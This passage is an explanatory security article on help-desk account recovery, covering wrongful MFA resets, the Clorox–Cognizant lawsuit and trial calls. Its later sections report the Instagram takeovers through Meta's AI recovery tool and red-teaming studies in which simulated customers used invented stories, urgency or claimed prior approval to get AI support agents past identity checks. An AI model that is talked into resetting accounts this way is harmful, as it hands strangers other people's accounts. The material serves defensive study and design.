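The times come from different attacks, and ReliaQuest counted from the phone call while the others counted from the intruder's first access. Investigators also tend to publish their fastest cases. CrowdStrike's averages for Scattered Spider were about 85 hours in 2023 and 35.5 hours in 2024, measured until the group deployed ransomware or lost its access. Even so, a warning sent at the moment of the reset would rarely prevent the early steps.

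With a waiting period, the help desk warns the account owner before activating the new authenticator. If the wait is 24 hours, about 86% of wrongful resets fail before the impostor gets in. A 48-hour wait would raise that to 98%.

The estimate is optimistic because it assumes that every owner eventually sees the warning. If a fifth never do, a 24-hour wait catches only 69%, and no wait can catch more than 80%. Attacks are also unlikely to come at random times. CrowdStrike reports that Scattered Spider often takes over accounts outside business hours, probably to delay the owner's report. Marks & Spencer took two days to notice the intruders who got in before Easter. An employer could count only working hours towards the wait, but someone who loses a phone on Friday evening might then be locked out until Tuesday.

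A 24-hour wait keeps every employee with a genuine request locked out for a day. The hypothetical help desk described earlier approves about 968 genuine resets and 0.2 wrongful ones a month. Over a year, making everyone wait would prevent about two wrongful resets and cause 11,600 days of lockout, or roughly 5,600 days for each wrongful reset prevented. At $300 a day, each one prevented would cost about $1.7 million. The wait would roughly break even if a wrongful reset had a 1 in 60 chance of causing a loss like MGM's $100 million. An employer whose ordinary accounts give access to very little should not impose the wait on everyone.

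A less disruptive option is to let the clerk back in at once, with reduced rights for the first day. The clerk could answer email and prepare the payroll, but not change anyone's bank details, register another authenticator, create mail-forwarding rules, connect outside applications or export the staff directory.

Such a list has to cover reading data as well as changing it. The intruder in CrowdStrike's timeline was searching shared files for passwords and network plans three minutes after logging in. At the manufacturer, documents that the finance chief could read almost certainly helped the intruders choose the administrator they impersonated next. An employer could block recently recovered accounts from reading IT documentation, which would rarely inconvenience someone like a payroll clerk.

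It could also restrict a recovered account to devices that the company manages. Two of Unit 42's cases show that a check after the reset can catch an impostor the help desk missed. In one, an impostor phoned a help desk repeatedly over several days, learned its procedures and got an MFA reset, but an alert about the login's location exposed the intruder within minutes. In the other, an impostor posing as a travelling executive got a reset and began exploring what the account could access. The company's access rules then flagged the unfamiliar device and location and blocked further progress.

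Device checks are more trustworthy than location checks. CrowdStrike reports that Scattered Spider often routes its logins through home internet connections near the account's real owner. The intruders at the manufacturer used a mobile carrier's IP addresses, which didn't trigger an alarm because they had no bad reputation.

Privileged accounts need few resets, so the full 24-hour wait is usually practical for them. But the owner's silence during the wait should not count as consent. A second person should reach the owner, and the new authenticator should stay inactive until then, even if the 24 hours have passed.

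### Finding a wrongful reset

Each record of a takeover looks ordinary on its own. A help desk logs a call from the clerk at 9:02 and a reset at 9:09, the login system logs a new phone at 9:10, and the directory logs an export at 9:15. Someone who sees all four together has good reason to call the clerk. Mandiant's *From Help Desk to Hypervisor* (2025) therefore advises companies to match each password reset, and any new MFA device that follows it, with help-desk tickets and call records. The first unusual action, such as the export, should appear alongside these records.

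A reset with no ticket may mean that an intruder is using an administrator's account. The intruders at the manufacturer reset MFA on three more accounts themselves, so a help desk checking only its own tickets would have missed those resets. They also registered the same phone number on more than one account, and Mandiant recommends an alert for this. Its 2026 guidance adds an alert when a single internet address registers MFA for three or more people within 10 minutes.

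The same guidance includes draft rules for detecting deleted security warnings. The rule for Google's mail system triggers after two deletions within half an hour, while the rule for Microsoft's triggers after one. An intruder who deletes a single warning, as in CrowdStrike's timeline, would not trigger the Google rule unless the company lowered its threshold.

Even a good alert will mostly flag genuine employees. Suppose an alert fires after 90% of wrongful resets and 5% of genuine ones. At the hypothetical help desk, it would produce about 48 false alarms and 0.18 true ones a month, or roughly 270 false alarms for every true one. Locking accounts automatically would shut out about 48 employees a month who had just regained access. Phoning each flagged employee instead, on a number recorded before the reset, would take perhaps four hours a month.

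Privileged accounts again justify a stricter rule. Mandiant recommends that companies treat every password reset on their most privileged accounts as a critical incident until someone proves it legitimate. Administrators should expect the interruption and announce planned resets beforehand.

Investigators of a wrongful reset depend on the records the organisation has kept. NIST requires services to log the time they bind an authenticator to an account and recommends logging the source, such as the internet address or device. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises organisations to keep logs long enough to investigate a compromised identity. If the help desk deletes call recordings after a week, investigators cannot use them later to check who asked for the reset.

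### Shutting the intruder out

Changing the password does not necessarily end an intrusion. After a login, the service gives the browser or app a token that keeps the session open. Depending on the service, that token may still work after a password change. An authenticator that the intruder has registered may also still work, and might even let the intruder reset the new password. The help desk has to end the sessions and remove the new authenticators as separate steps, which are also separate in Microsoft's controls.

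The response also needs to cover outside applications, which get their own token when a user authorises them to read a mailbox. In the data thefts covered by its 2026 guidance, Mandiant links one such application to the deletion of security emails. It advises companies to disable the compromised accounts and revoke sessions and application authorisations across the login system and connected services. During the response, the company should also pause new MFA registrations and restrict self-service resets, so that the intruder can't use either to come back.

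If the help desk starts by resetting the password, an intruder with an open session may register another phone before the agent has finished. Disabling the account first prevents this but also locks out the clerk, which is usually acceptable for an hour or two. The agent can then end the sessions, remove every authenticator added since the suspicious call, delete app passwords and mail rules, and finally reset the password. Some applications keep accepting a token until it expires, so someone should watch the account's activity after the repair.

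The search has to extend beyond the first account. Mandiant's checklist covers access keys, newly enrolled computers and changes to login requirements. At the manufacturer, the intruders used their administrator account to remove the second MFA check from several critical applications. Repairing the finance chief's account alone would not have undone that change.

Public websites give users much less help with these steps than with a forgotten password. *A Transcontinental Analysis of Account Remediation Protocols of Popular Websites* (Markert, Adhikari and Das, 2023) examined advice on 158 sites drawn from the 50 most popular in each of 30 countries. It divided repair into discovering the compromise, recovering the account, limiting the intruder's access, restoring the service and preventing another attack. The countries formed ten groups, and the shares below range from the lowest group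 to the highest.

| Advice to the user | Share of sites |
|---|---|
| Reset the password | 88–92% |
| Check the account's settings | 57–71% |
| Review active sessions | 38–48% |
| Review or remove activity and content | 22–34% |
| Sign out everywhere | 19–29% |

A user who followed the typical site's advice would therefore change the password but might leave the intruder logged in. Markert and colleagues note that signing out only unknown sessions is less disruptive but requires users to tell their own sessions from the intruder's. Signing out everywhere avoids that difficulty and is easier to explain to an upset user over the phone.

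The study measured published advice, but a site may have a sign-out button that its help pages don't mention. The ten groups also share many of the same global sites, so the similar figures across continents are not fully independent. Employers have less excuse for the gap because their administrators can end users' sessions themselves.

### Returning the account

When the real employee calls to object to a reset, the help desk has two people claiming to be the same employee. It should freeze the account immediately but not give either caller access. If a complaint were enough to get a new login, an impostor could get in by falsely reporting a wrongful reset.

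Freezing an account can require less proof than restoring access to it, since a mistaken freeze does less harm. NIST recommends letting owners report a compromised authenticator with a single factor, such as a password.

To get the account back, the clerk has to pass a stricter check than the one the impostor passed. The intruder may have read the clerk's email and personnel record and replaced the phone number on file, so the help desk should use only evidence from before the suspicious call, or have the clerk come to an office. The clerk's old phone is useful if the service suspended its passkey instead of deleting it, because an impostor who got in by telephone is unlikely to have that phone and be able to unlock it.

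Contact details registered in advance also help owners recover hijacked accounts. *Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion* (Bursztein, Benko and colleagues, 2014) studied accounts hijacked manually rather than with botnets. According to SecurityWeek, secret questions and manual review restored access only 14% of the time, far less often than text messages or a secondary email address. The study covered consumer accounts more than a decade ago. An employer's manual review should do far better because the employer can meet its staff in person.

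Once the clerk has bound a new authenticator from a company device, the help desk can lift the freeze. The clerk and a colleague should then review the account's activity from when the intruder controlled it, starting with changes to salary payments and messages sent in the clerk's name. Recipients of those messages need a warning through another channel, since they may have acted on a request from the clerk's real address.

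## Staffing, outsourcing and testing a help desk

A careful reset procedure protects an account only if help-desk agents follow it on every call. In August 2023, Clorox, a US maker of household products, had a written procedure for verifying callers. The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* reports Clorox's claim that agents ignored the procedure several times in one day and let an impostor into the company's network. The agents worked for Cognizant, an IT services company that Clorox is suing for $380 million.

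### Why agents skip checks

Employers often judge help-desk staff by how fast they close requests and how satisfied callers are. BeyondMachines, a small security news site, warns that attackers can pressure agents into bypassing controls, and recommends that agents work more slowly. This advice is opinion rather than data, but simple arithmetic supports it.

Suppose a reset takes five minutes without an identity check and nine minutes with one. On 1,000 requests a month, the checks add about 67 hours of work, and an agent who skips them looks more productive. That agent also tends to get better satisfaction scores, because genuine employees who fail a check often complain, while an impostor who gets a reset has no reason to.

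Experience can also persuade agents that the check is pointless. The hypothetical help desk described earlier gets 1,000 reset requests a month, two of them from impostors. If ten agents share the work equally, each hears from an impostor about once every five months. In that time, the agent also handles 499 genuine requests and turns away about 15 colleagues, because the check rejects 3% of genuine callers. An agent who skipped the check whenever a caller sounded plausible would nearly always be right, and might never hear about the one mistake because the damage would appear later and in another department.

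An impostor who is refused can also call again and may reach a different agent. At the 5% success rate per call used earlier, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent calls is about 64%.

Keeping that figure below 5% would require agents to let through only about one impostor in 390. Limiting the number of attempts is easier. If software blocks telephone resets on an account after two failed checks, the attacker's chance of getting that account falls to just under 10%. The attacker can then start again with another employee's name, so the help desk also needs an alert for a run of failures across different accounts. The block also lets anyone lock out the payroll clerk by failing two checks in the clerk's name. The clerk then needs a way to reset the account without the telephone, such as visiting an office.

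### Test calls and training

Staff who have no reason to expect a deceptive call can be very easy to fool. In *User Awareness Measurement Through Social Engineering* (2011), a tester phoned 56 people at six Turkish public agencies and got passwords from 38 of them (68%). The success rate was 50% at two agencies and 100% at another, but with only about nine calls per agency on average, much of that variation could be chance.

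The result is weak evidence about help desks. The people who answered were ordinary computer users, and the tester posed as a new member of the IT department. Someone attacking a help desk instead poses as an employee who needs IT's help. A help-desk agent should have a procedure for such calls, while an ordinary user may not. But the agent's job is to grant resets, so an impostor's request sounds routine.

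No one can tell from a single success rate whether training would have lowered it, or from a record of completed training whether agents changed their behaviour. CSO Online's *Clorox sues Cognizant for $380M over alleged helpdesk failures in cyberattack* reports that a Cognizant team leader confirmed in February 2023 that agents had learned Clorox's new procedure, with the comment "Educated the team". Clorox alleges that agents failed to follow it six months later.

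An employer can measure the effect of training by giving it to a randomly chosen half of its agents and then placing the same trial calls to both halves. If training cut the share of impostors who succeed from 20% to 5%, the employer would need about 75 calls to each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A small help desk would have to spread these calls over many months. The employer could repeat the calls later to see whether the effect had faded, which seems likely if agents still face the same speed targets and complaints.

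### Clorox's account of the calls

Cognizant had run Clorox's help desk for about ten years under an agreement signed in 2013. According to Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025), agents were supposed to send anyone who wanted a password reset to MyID, Clorox's tool for verifying employees and letting them reset their passwords. If MyID was unavailable, the agent had to ask for the caller's MyID username and manager's name. After a reset, the agent had to email both the employee and the manager.

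The complaint contains partial transcripts of the calls, so it gives far more detail than MGM Resorts has disclosed about its own breach. The complaint uses the names Employee 1 and Employee 2 for the two employees whose accounts the caller obtained. The sequence below follows The Record's summary.

| Account | Call | What the caller obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | First | New passwords for Okta and the company's private network, then a reset of Microsoft MFA |
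| Employee 1 | Second | Another reset of Microsoft MFA |
| Employee 1 | Third | Another reset of the Okta login |
| Employee 1 | Not clear | A new phone number for text-message codes |
| Employee 2 | Two further calls | Resets of Okta and Microsoft MFA |

The Record dates Employee 1's calls to 11 August 2023, but CPO Magazine's *Clorox Sues Cognizant for Alleged IT Help Desk Failures* describes three calls over two days. Clorox alleges that the agents never verified the caller or sent the required emails.

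In one call, the impostor said, "I don't have a password, so I can't connect," and the agent offered to provide one. The new password began with "Welcome". If the help desk regularly used that pattern, an attacker might have been able to guess other temporary passwords. Judged only on speed and courtesy, the agent handled the call well, and according to CPO Magazine even offered to wait on the line while the caller tried the password.

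Computer Weekly's *Scattered Spider victim Clorox sues helpdesk provider* identifies Employee 2 as a member of Clorox's cybersecurity team. The intruder used Employee 2's account to gain greater privileges and began moving through the network. Many press reports attribute the attack to Scattered Spider, although The Record says no group has taken credit for it.

Clorox says it detected the intrusion within three hours, but the three hours probably did not start with the first call. CPO Magazine counts from the deployment of ransomware, although The Record says the heavily redacted complaint never confirms that the attack involved ransomware. Infosecurity Magazine's *Clorox Sues IT Service Provider Cognizant for Causing 2023 Cyber-Attack* dates the first sign of suspicious activity to Monday 14 August. The calls were on Friday 11 August, so an email to Employee 1's manager that day could have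 given Clorox up to three days' warning if the manager had read it before the weekend.

The written procedure was also weak. An attacker who has researched the company may know a manager's name and an employee's username, so an agent who followed the backup procedure exactly might still have let this caller in. Sending the caller to MyID first would probably have been a bigger obstacle, although that depends on how MyID verified people. The email to the manager also mattered, because the intruder could have deleted the employee's email.

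### The claim and Cognizant's reply

Clorox seeks $380 million plus punitive damages. About $49 million of the $380 million is for repairing the damage, and most of the rest is for business it lost when it had to pause manufacturing and process orders by hand. Its sales volume fell 6% in the six months after the attack. Clorox has reported receiving $100 million from insurers.

Clorox's lawsuit, filed in July 2025, alleged breach of contract, breach of the duty of good faith, gross negligence and intentional misrepresentation. Clorox described gross negligence as "an extreme departure from the ordinary standard of care". The misrepresentation claim appears to concern Cognizant's assurances that it had trained its staff.

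Clorox also accuses Cognizant of making the damage worse during the response. It alleges that Cognizant took more than an hour to reinstall a security tool, which should have taken 15 minutes, and that it supplied incorrect lists of network addresses, which delayed containment by eight hours. It also alleges that Cognizant said it could not restore certain databases, which another contractor later restored.

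CRN's *Clorox Sues Cognizant For Allegedly Providing Network Credentials Without Authentication* quotes a reply from Jeff DeMarrais, Cognizant's chief communications officer. He said that Clorox had hired Cognizant for "a narrow scope of help desk services", that Cognizant "reasonably performed" them, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. He called it shocking that a company of Clorox's size had "such an inept internal cybersecurity system".

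The statement does not deny that agents made the resets. Its argument about scope is weaker for the calls than for what followed them, because resetting passwords was part of the service Clorox had bought. Its criticism of Clorox's own security is stronger, because Clorox let the same help desk reset a security employee's account by telephone, and apparently nothing in Clorox's systems stopped an agent from completing a reset without checking the caller's identity. Both companies could therefore be partly responsible, and the court may then have to decide how much of the $380 million resulted from the calls.

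The transcripts are strong evidence if they are accurate, but Clorox chose which parts to publish. Maxie Reynolds, a social-engineering specialist with no role in the case, told Reuters that a fair judgement required the full transcripts. Reynolds added that if the callers only had to ask, this was negligence, not social engineering (*Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking*, Reuters, republished by Insurance Journal, 2025).

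In March 2026, a California judge dismissed the claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of Clorox's lawsuit against Cognizant proceed, according to *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026). The ruling does not establish that the remaining claims are true. News outlets do not appear to have reported any later ruling as of early December 2026.

### What an outsourcing contract should settle

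The contract should list every action that requires an identity check. Press accounts describe the MyID steps as part of the password procedure, but the caller also obtained MFA resets and a new phone number. Clorox says it had a general rule against resetting any credentials without verifying the caller. Listing passwords, authenticators, phone numbers and email addresses would leave less room for argument about which changes require a check.

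The contract should also specify what proof of identity an agent may accept and what happens to a caller who can't provide it. Prabhjyot Kaur, an Everest Group analyst quoted by CSO Online, wants contracts to require multi-factor verification and a supervisor's approval for changes to credentials. That approval adds little unless the supervisor makes a separate check.

Software should send the warnings to the employee and the manager, so that a hurried agent cannot skip sending them. The contractor should also report failed checks to the employer promptly. If it reports only completed resets, the employer will not see an attacker's unsuccessful attempts.

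The employer needs the right to listen to call recordings at any time, not just after a breach. Clorox's service desk manager met Cognizant's team managers every week, but from meetings Clorox could learn only what those managers believed or were willing to report. If agents skip the identity check on a fifth of resets, someone who listens to 20 randomly chosen reset calls has a 99% chance of hearing at least one such failure. Clorox alleges repeated failures, which suggest a habit, at least for the agent or agents involved, so such a sample might have exposed it earlier. Recordings may contain personal details and passwords, so the contract should limit who can hear them and how long the contractor keeps them.

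For emergencies, the contract should set deadlines for disabling accounts and restoring security tools, and name people who can do both at night. The employer should rehearse these steps with the contractor. Otherwise, the employer may discover during an attack that the contractor cannot meet the deadlines.

Deciding who pays is harder because a breach can cost far more than the service. Contractors usually limit their liability, and Kaur notes that losses like Clorox's can far exceed the limits common in IT outsourcing. If a contractor's liability stops at its annual fee of $5 million, and a $380 million breach has a 1% chance of happening each year, the contractor's expected loss is $50,000 a year and the customer's is $3.75 million.

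Suppose checking callers would halve the risk. The 67 hours a month from the earlier example come to about 800 hours a year, which cost $32,000 at $40 an hour. The contractor would spend $32,000 to save $25,000, while the customer would save almost $1.9 million. If the customer pays separately for the checking time, the contractor no longer loses money by checking callers properly. The customer still has to listen to recordings to make sure it gets the checks it pays for.

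A contract without a liability limit would give the contractor more reason to be careful, but few contractors would accept one at a price the customer would pay. A limit may not fully protect the contractor. Cognizant's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to investors, warns that courts may not always enforce its limits and that its insurance may not cover a large claim. Such limits often do not apply to gross negligence, which may be one reason Clorox alleged it as well as breach of contract.

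Cognizant also says that some of its contracts require it to cover customers against third-party claims, including those arising from its gross negligence. This could help a customer whose employees sue over stolen data, but it would not normally cover the customer's own lost sales, which make up most of Clorox's claim. A customer should therefore check that the contract deals with both kinds of loss, and insure what the contractor will not or could not pay.

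The same filing describes several lawsuits in detail but does not name Clorox's. Cognizant says it does not expect the legal proceedings it leaves out to have a material effect on its financial position. An attack that stopped production at the customer may therefore have caused a loss that the contractor can absorb.

### Testing the help desk with trial calls

In an authorised trial call, a tester phones the help desk in someone else's name and asks for a reset. The employer and the contractor should approve the test in writing, including who will call, when, and which accounts the tester may ask to have reset. A manager on duty should know about the test, so that an agent who reports the call as suspicious does not set off a full emergency response.

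Testers should prepare using information an outsider could learn. In *Towards a Security Lifecycle Model against Social Engineering Attacks* (2015), the tester searched organisations' websites for staff names, phone numbers, forms, procedures and details of outside support companies. The tester later interviewed employees who had given away sensitive information. Interviews like these can show whether an agent misunderstood the rule, was trying to meet a speed target or could not get the verification tool to work.

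In the Turkish tests, IT staff had to ask users who had disclosed their passwords to change them. An employer can avoid exposing real accounts by testing with fictional employees who have ordinary-looking records and no access to anything valuable. If the test uses a volunteer's account, someone should be ready to reverse the reset immediately.

Some trial callers should be genuine employees with awkward problems, such as a recent name change or a manager who has just left. An agent who refuses everyone would pass a test with only impostors. The employer should also check what happens after each call, including whether the warnings arrive and whether the next agent can see any earlier refusal.

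A test may prove little even if agents refuse every call. Suppose a tester posing as an employee makes 30 calls and agents refuse them all. A help desk that lets through 9.5% of impostors would still produce that result 5% of the time (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the employer can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate at which impostors get through is no higher than about 9.5%. The table gives this upper limit for other numbers of test calls, and the chance that a real attacker would succeed at least once in 20 calls if the true rate were at that limit.

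| Trial calls, all refused | Highest plausible success rate per call | Attacker's chance over 20 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Over 99% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 86% |
| 59 | 5% | 64% |
| 100 | 3% | 45% |
| 299 | 1% | 18% |

If one of the 30 calls succeeds, the upper limit rises to about 15%, but the employer can trace how the call succeeded and fix the cause. Trial calls are more useful for finding weaknesses than for certifying that a help desk is safe.

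The calculation assumes that the trial calls resemble real attacks and that each has the same chance of success. Agents may recognise a tester's voice or warn one another, and a determined criminal may prepare better than the tester. Agents also differ. Suppose one of 20 agents grants every request and the other 19 refuse all impostors. The average failure rate is 5%, but a tester who makes 15 calls to each of two randomly chosen agents has a 90% chance of missing that agent. Calling each of the 20 agents once would reveal the problem. Tests should therefore cover every agent and shift, including nights and weekends.

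Employers should be careful about punishing agents who fail. An agent who expects to be fired for one wrongful reset may refuse anyone with an unusual problem, or hide a mistake that the help desk could still reverse. But it may be right to remove the power to reset accounts from an agent who repeatedly fails to follow a clear rule.

### How much to leave to the agent's judgement

An employer can set up its software so that an agent cannot complete a reset until the caller passes a technical check, such as entering a saved code on a web page or having the caller's manager approve the request from the manager's own login. An impostor would gain nothing by calling again to find a more lenient agent, because no agent could skip the check. An agent under pressure could also truthfully say that the system does not allow the reset.

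Darren James, a product manager at Specops Software, argues in CPO Magazine that companies running help desks should offer self-service resets from any device at any time, "so there can be no exceptions made". James also wants mandatory verification for all other calls. Specops sells products for this purpose, so it has an interest in the recommendation, but Clorox's allegation that agents could ignore an existing rule supports much of it.

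The block has to cover every change that could help someone pass the check. The caller in the Clorox case allegedly got an agent to record a new phone number, which would defeat any check that relied on texted codes.

Some genuine employees will fail any fixed check. They may have lost every device in a fire, their manager may have left last week, or the verification system may be out of service. If they have no official way back in, colleagues may lend them a login, which is harder to trace than a documented exception.

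A small exceptions team can handle these cases better than the agent who answered the call. At the hypothetical help desk, about 32 callers a month fail the check. The team could spend an hour on each, or 32 hours a month. The team would meet nearly two impostors a month, while an ordinary agent meets one every five months, so it would have much more practice and better reason to be suspicious.

The team should accept cases only through the help desk's system, never by direct phone call. It can decide which evidence fits an unusual case, but two people should examine that evidence separately, and the restored account should start with reduced rights. The team should not be able to waive the in-person visit for a privileged account. Its members' own accounts need the same protection, because an attacker who took over one could approve exceptions.

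## Letting software handle recovery requests

Some organisations let an AI support agent answer recovery requests instead of help-desk staff. The agent is a language model (a system that reads and writes ordinary text) connected to tools that can look up accounts and send reset links. In March 2026, Meta announced such an assistant for Facebook and Instagram (Meta, 2026). The company promised help at any hour, including password resets, with replies typically in under five seconds. About a month later, strangers began using an AI-assisted recovery tool to take over Instagram accounts.

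### The Instagram thefts

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, describes the flaw. People locked out of Instagram could ask the tool to send a password-reset link to their email address. The system failed to check that the address belonged to the account, so a stranger who named someone else's account and gave their own address received the link.

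The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists a breach that began on 17 April, was discovered on 31 May and affected 20,225 people. That is an average of about 460 people a day over 44 days. The thefts may have been much rarer at first, since Krebs on Security (2026) reports that instructions began spreading on the messaging service Telegram on 31 May.

Meta called its count an upper bound. It covers users without MFA whose passwords were reset through the tool and whose accounts an outsider had probably entered, though some of those logins may have come from the real owners. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) relays a *New York Times* report that about 34,000 users were affected and roughly 20,000 accounts were compromised. Thousands more reportedly lost their usernames or temporarily lost control of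 their profiles, and it is unclear why Meta's count would leave them out.

Short usernames were a common target because thieves can resell them. According to Krebs on Security, the hackers put the resale value of the names they took at more than half a million dollars. Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026) warned Instagram users that the intruder might also have reached their connected Facebook and Threads accounts.

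### What failed at Meta

404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reported that hackers took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI chatbot to change the email address on them. A hacker's video shows a request of only a few lines, without an elaborate story. The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot* reports that TechCrunch confirmed the mailbox in the video received the verification code. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, describes the chatbot as having been tricked.

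Meta told regulators that the tool "functioned as intended" and that a bug in "a separate code path" had skipped the address check. Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached* quotes a spokesperson's statement that internal checks had failed but "it wasn't due to the AI agent itself".

These explanations are compatible because the hackers saw only the conversation, in which the chatbot seemed to give accounts to anyone who asked, while Meta could examine the code behind it. The short request supports Meta's explanation, since overcoming a model's refusals would probably have taken more than a few polite lines. Meta also promised to fix the address check before relaunching the tool and listed no change to the model among its remedies.

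Still, Meta has an interest in clearing its AI products of blame, and it does not appear to have published the model's instructions. If those instructions required the model to confirm who owned an account, the model failed too. "Functioned as intended" also relies on a narrow definition of the tool, because a recovery tool that sends links to strangers does not work, whichever part is at fault.

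According to Meta, the thefts happened because no code enforced a rule. An attacker who manipulates a model into breaking a rule exploits a different weakness. Better training may make the model harder to manipulate, but it cannot add a missing check. Adding the check addresses both problems for that one action, because the system would not send a forbidden link even if a manipulated model requested it. Willison (2026), a software developer, thought the Instagram method barely counted as manipulating a model, and warned against connecting support bots in ways that allow "one-shot account takeovers".

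It is also unclear when the thefts stopped. Meta told Nebraska that it disabled the tool, removed the faulty code path and cancelled outstanding reset links on the day it identified the attacks. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reported that more users lost access on Tuesday 2 June, a day after a Meta spokesperson had declared the problem fixed. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* quoted hackers' claims that Meta had removed only the "Get Support" button and that scripts could still reach the service behind it. Nobody has confirmed this, and some owners may have mistaken Meta's own security notices for new attacks. Still, anyone closing a recovery route should test the closure by sending a request directly to the server, because removing a button doesn't block requests made without it.

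### Whether MFA protected the accounts

According to Meta, a thief with a new password could log in only if the owner had not turned on MFA. Krebs on Security reported that the hackers who released the video also said their method failed on accounts with any form of MFA. Their agreement with Meta is fairly strong evidence, because hackers boasting about a method have no obvious reason to understate what it can do.

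Other reports contradict this. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, wrote that changing the email address let the attackers complete two-factor authentication, and Quartz reported that the flaw bypassed it. Both probably confuse the code sent to the new email address with the code from a phone or authenticator app that Instagram's MFA requires at login. In the published method, the thief repeated the emailed code to the chatbot, which proved only that the thief could read the new mailbox.

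The best evidence against Meta comes from Jane Manchun Wong, a researcher known for examining apps' code. Wong told followers that a secondary account had been taken over despite MFA, and that the password on Wong's main account had changed. The changed password does not mean that the thief got into the main account. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* reported that hackers could request resets even on accounts with MFA. That could explain what happened to the main account, but someone may have taken over the secondary account in another way. Meta's figure of 20,225 includes only accounts without MFA, so it cannot show whether hackers also took over accounts with MFA.

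MFA therefore very probably blocked this method, although Wong's report remains unexplained. MFA worked because the tool replaced the password but not the second factor. On many of the websites that Amft and colleagues tested, recovery also let the user bypass the second factor. If Meta's tool had been able to reset both, the same bug would have exposed every account the tool could reach.

### How well AI agents keep to identity rules

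Researchers test AI support agents by having a second model play a customer who wants something the rules forbid. The conversations take place in a simulated shop or airline, so a wrong decision harms nobody.

In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) gave a simulated shop's agent a simple rule to authenticate customers before taking sensitive actions, and a tool for doing so. Their attacking software read the shop's policy, planned a deceptive story and withheld facts that would lead to a refusal. In 30 scenarios with four attempts each, it got past the rule in 6.7% of attempts against GPT-4o and 46.7% against Qwen2.5-70B, both now old models.

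In the same team's airline test, a single attempt against GPT-4o succeeded 70% of the time, and at least one of two attempts succeeded 79.2% of the time. If the attempts were independent, the second figure would be 1 − 0.3² = 91%, so some requests must have succeeded nearly every time and others hardly ever. An attacker whose request fails may therefore gain less by repeating it to software than by calling a different human agent, but a request that works once is likely to work again.

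*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 17 kinds of forbidden request, three of which concerned account recovery: changing a recovery contact, changing a recovery phone number, and redirecting a password-reset link. GPT-5.6 Sol played a customer who did not know the shop's policy. In the main test, this customer followed a planned story and changed tactics after each refusal, for example by claiming urgency or a previous agent's approval. The table compares this customer with one who had the same goal but no planned tactics, and with one who first made a genuine, unrelated request.

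| Model acting as support agent | Failures, no planned tactics | Failures, planned story | Failures, genuine request first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12% | 28% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20% | 34% | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22% | 36% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17% | 42% | 66% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 29% | 47% | 64% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 23% | 48% | 64% |

The failure rates also include cases in which an agent resisted the forbidden request but then did not complete a permitted alternative that the customer had accepted. They cover matters such as late returns and promotional credits too, so they are not rates of account theft.

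Planned tactics nearly doubled the average failure rate, from 20% to 39%, and a genuine request beforehand raised it to 56%. Hashemi Rad and colleagues also sent two of the models the full policy again just before the attack. Their failure rate was 51.3% with the reminder and 50.4% without it, so an employer should not expect more instructions to solve the problem.

Neither team put human agents through the same conversations, so the results do not show whether software is easier to deceive than people. Models also imitate customers imperfectly. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared people with simulated users on 165 customer-service tasks and found that they behaved differently. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) concludes that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for people. A human impostor might therefore do better or worse than these rates suggest.

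### What a conversation cannot show

A better model may resist persuasion, but it cannot tell two situations apart if the information it has is the same in both. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this for agents that look up records in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*. If everything an agent can read is the same whether one customer or two match a name, the agent is equally likely in both cases to act before asking a question.

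The same reasoning applies to owners and impostors. Take every pattern that could occur in a conversation and compare how often owners and impostors produce it. The largest difference is called the total variation distance, *d*. For any agent that decides from the conversation alone,

P(reset | impostor) ≥ P(reset | owner) − d.

If impostors have researched their targets so well that *d* is only 0.3, an agent that helps 97% of owners must also help at least 67% of impostors, however capable it is. It can help fewer impostors by refusing more owners, or it can increase *d* by demanding evidence that impostors cannot produce.

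Zhao and colleagues also measured how much tool design matters. They took 87 tasks from a simulated shop and added a second customer with the same name and postal code as the person asking for help. Thirteen models handled the requests using four versions of the customer lookup. The customers were truthful and knew their own street address.

| What the lookup returned | Agent changed the wrong account | Agent revealed the other customer's data | Agent completed the task |
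|---|---|---|---|
| Only the other customer | 26% | 92% | 12% |
| Both customers | 4% | 30% | 55% |
| Both, with streets partly hidden | 1% | 8% | 65% |
| Nothing until the street matched | 0% | 0% | 67% |

The agents completed 66% of tasks when there was no second customer, so checking the street on the server prevented the harm without measurably reducing task completion. Hiding part of each street worked less well than the table suggests. Agents often read out the choices to find out which customer they were dealing with, and in nearly two-thirds of the relevant conversations they named the other customer's street.

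Two of the newest models still changed the wrong account in about one conversation in five when the lookup returned only the other customer's record. In separate tests, the newest models reliably investigated a second record if a tool's output showed that it existed. They failed here because the lookup result didn't show that there was a second record.

Like a staff number, a street address helps to find the right record but does not prove who is asking.

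### Letting code decide

In a safer design, the model collects the request and ordinary code decides whether the evidence is sufficient. Suppose the payroll clerk, whose phone is missing, writes to the employer's AI support agent. The model works out which account the clerk means and what the clerk has lost, then passes the account name and the requested action to a separate program.

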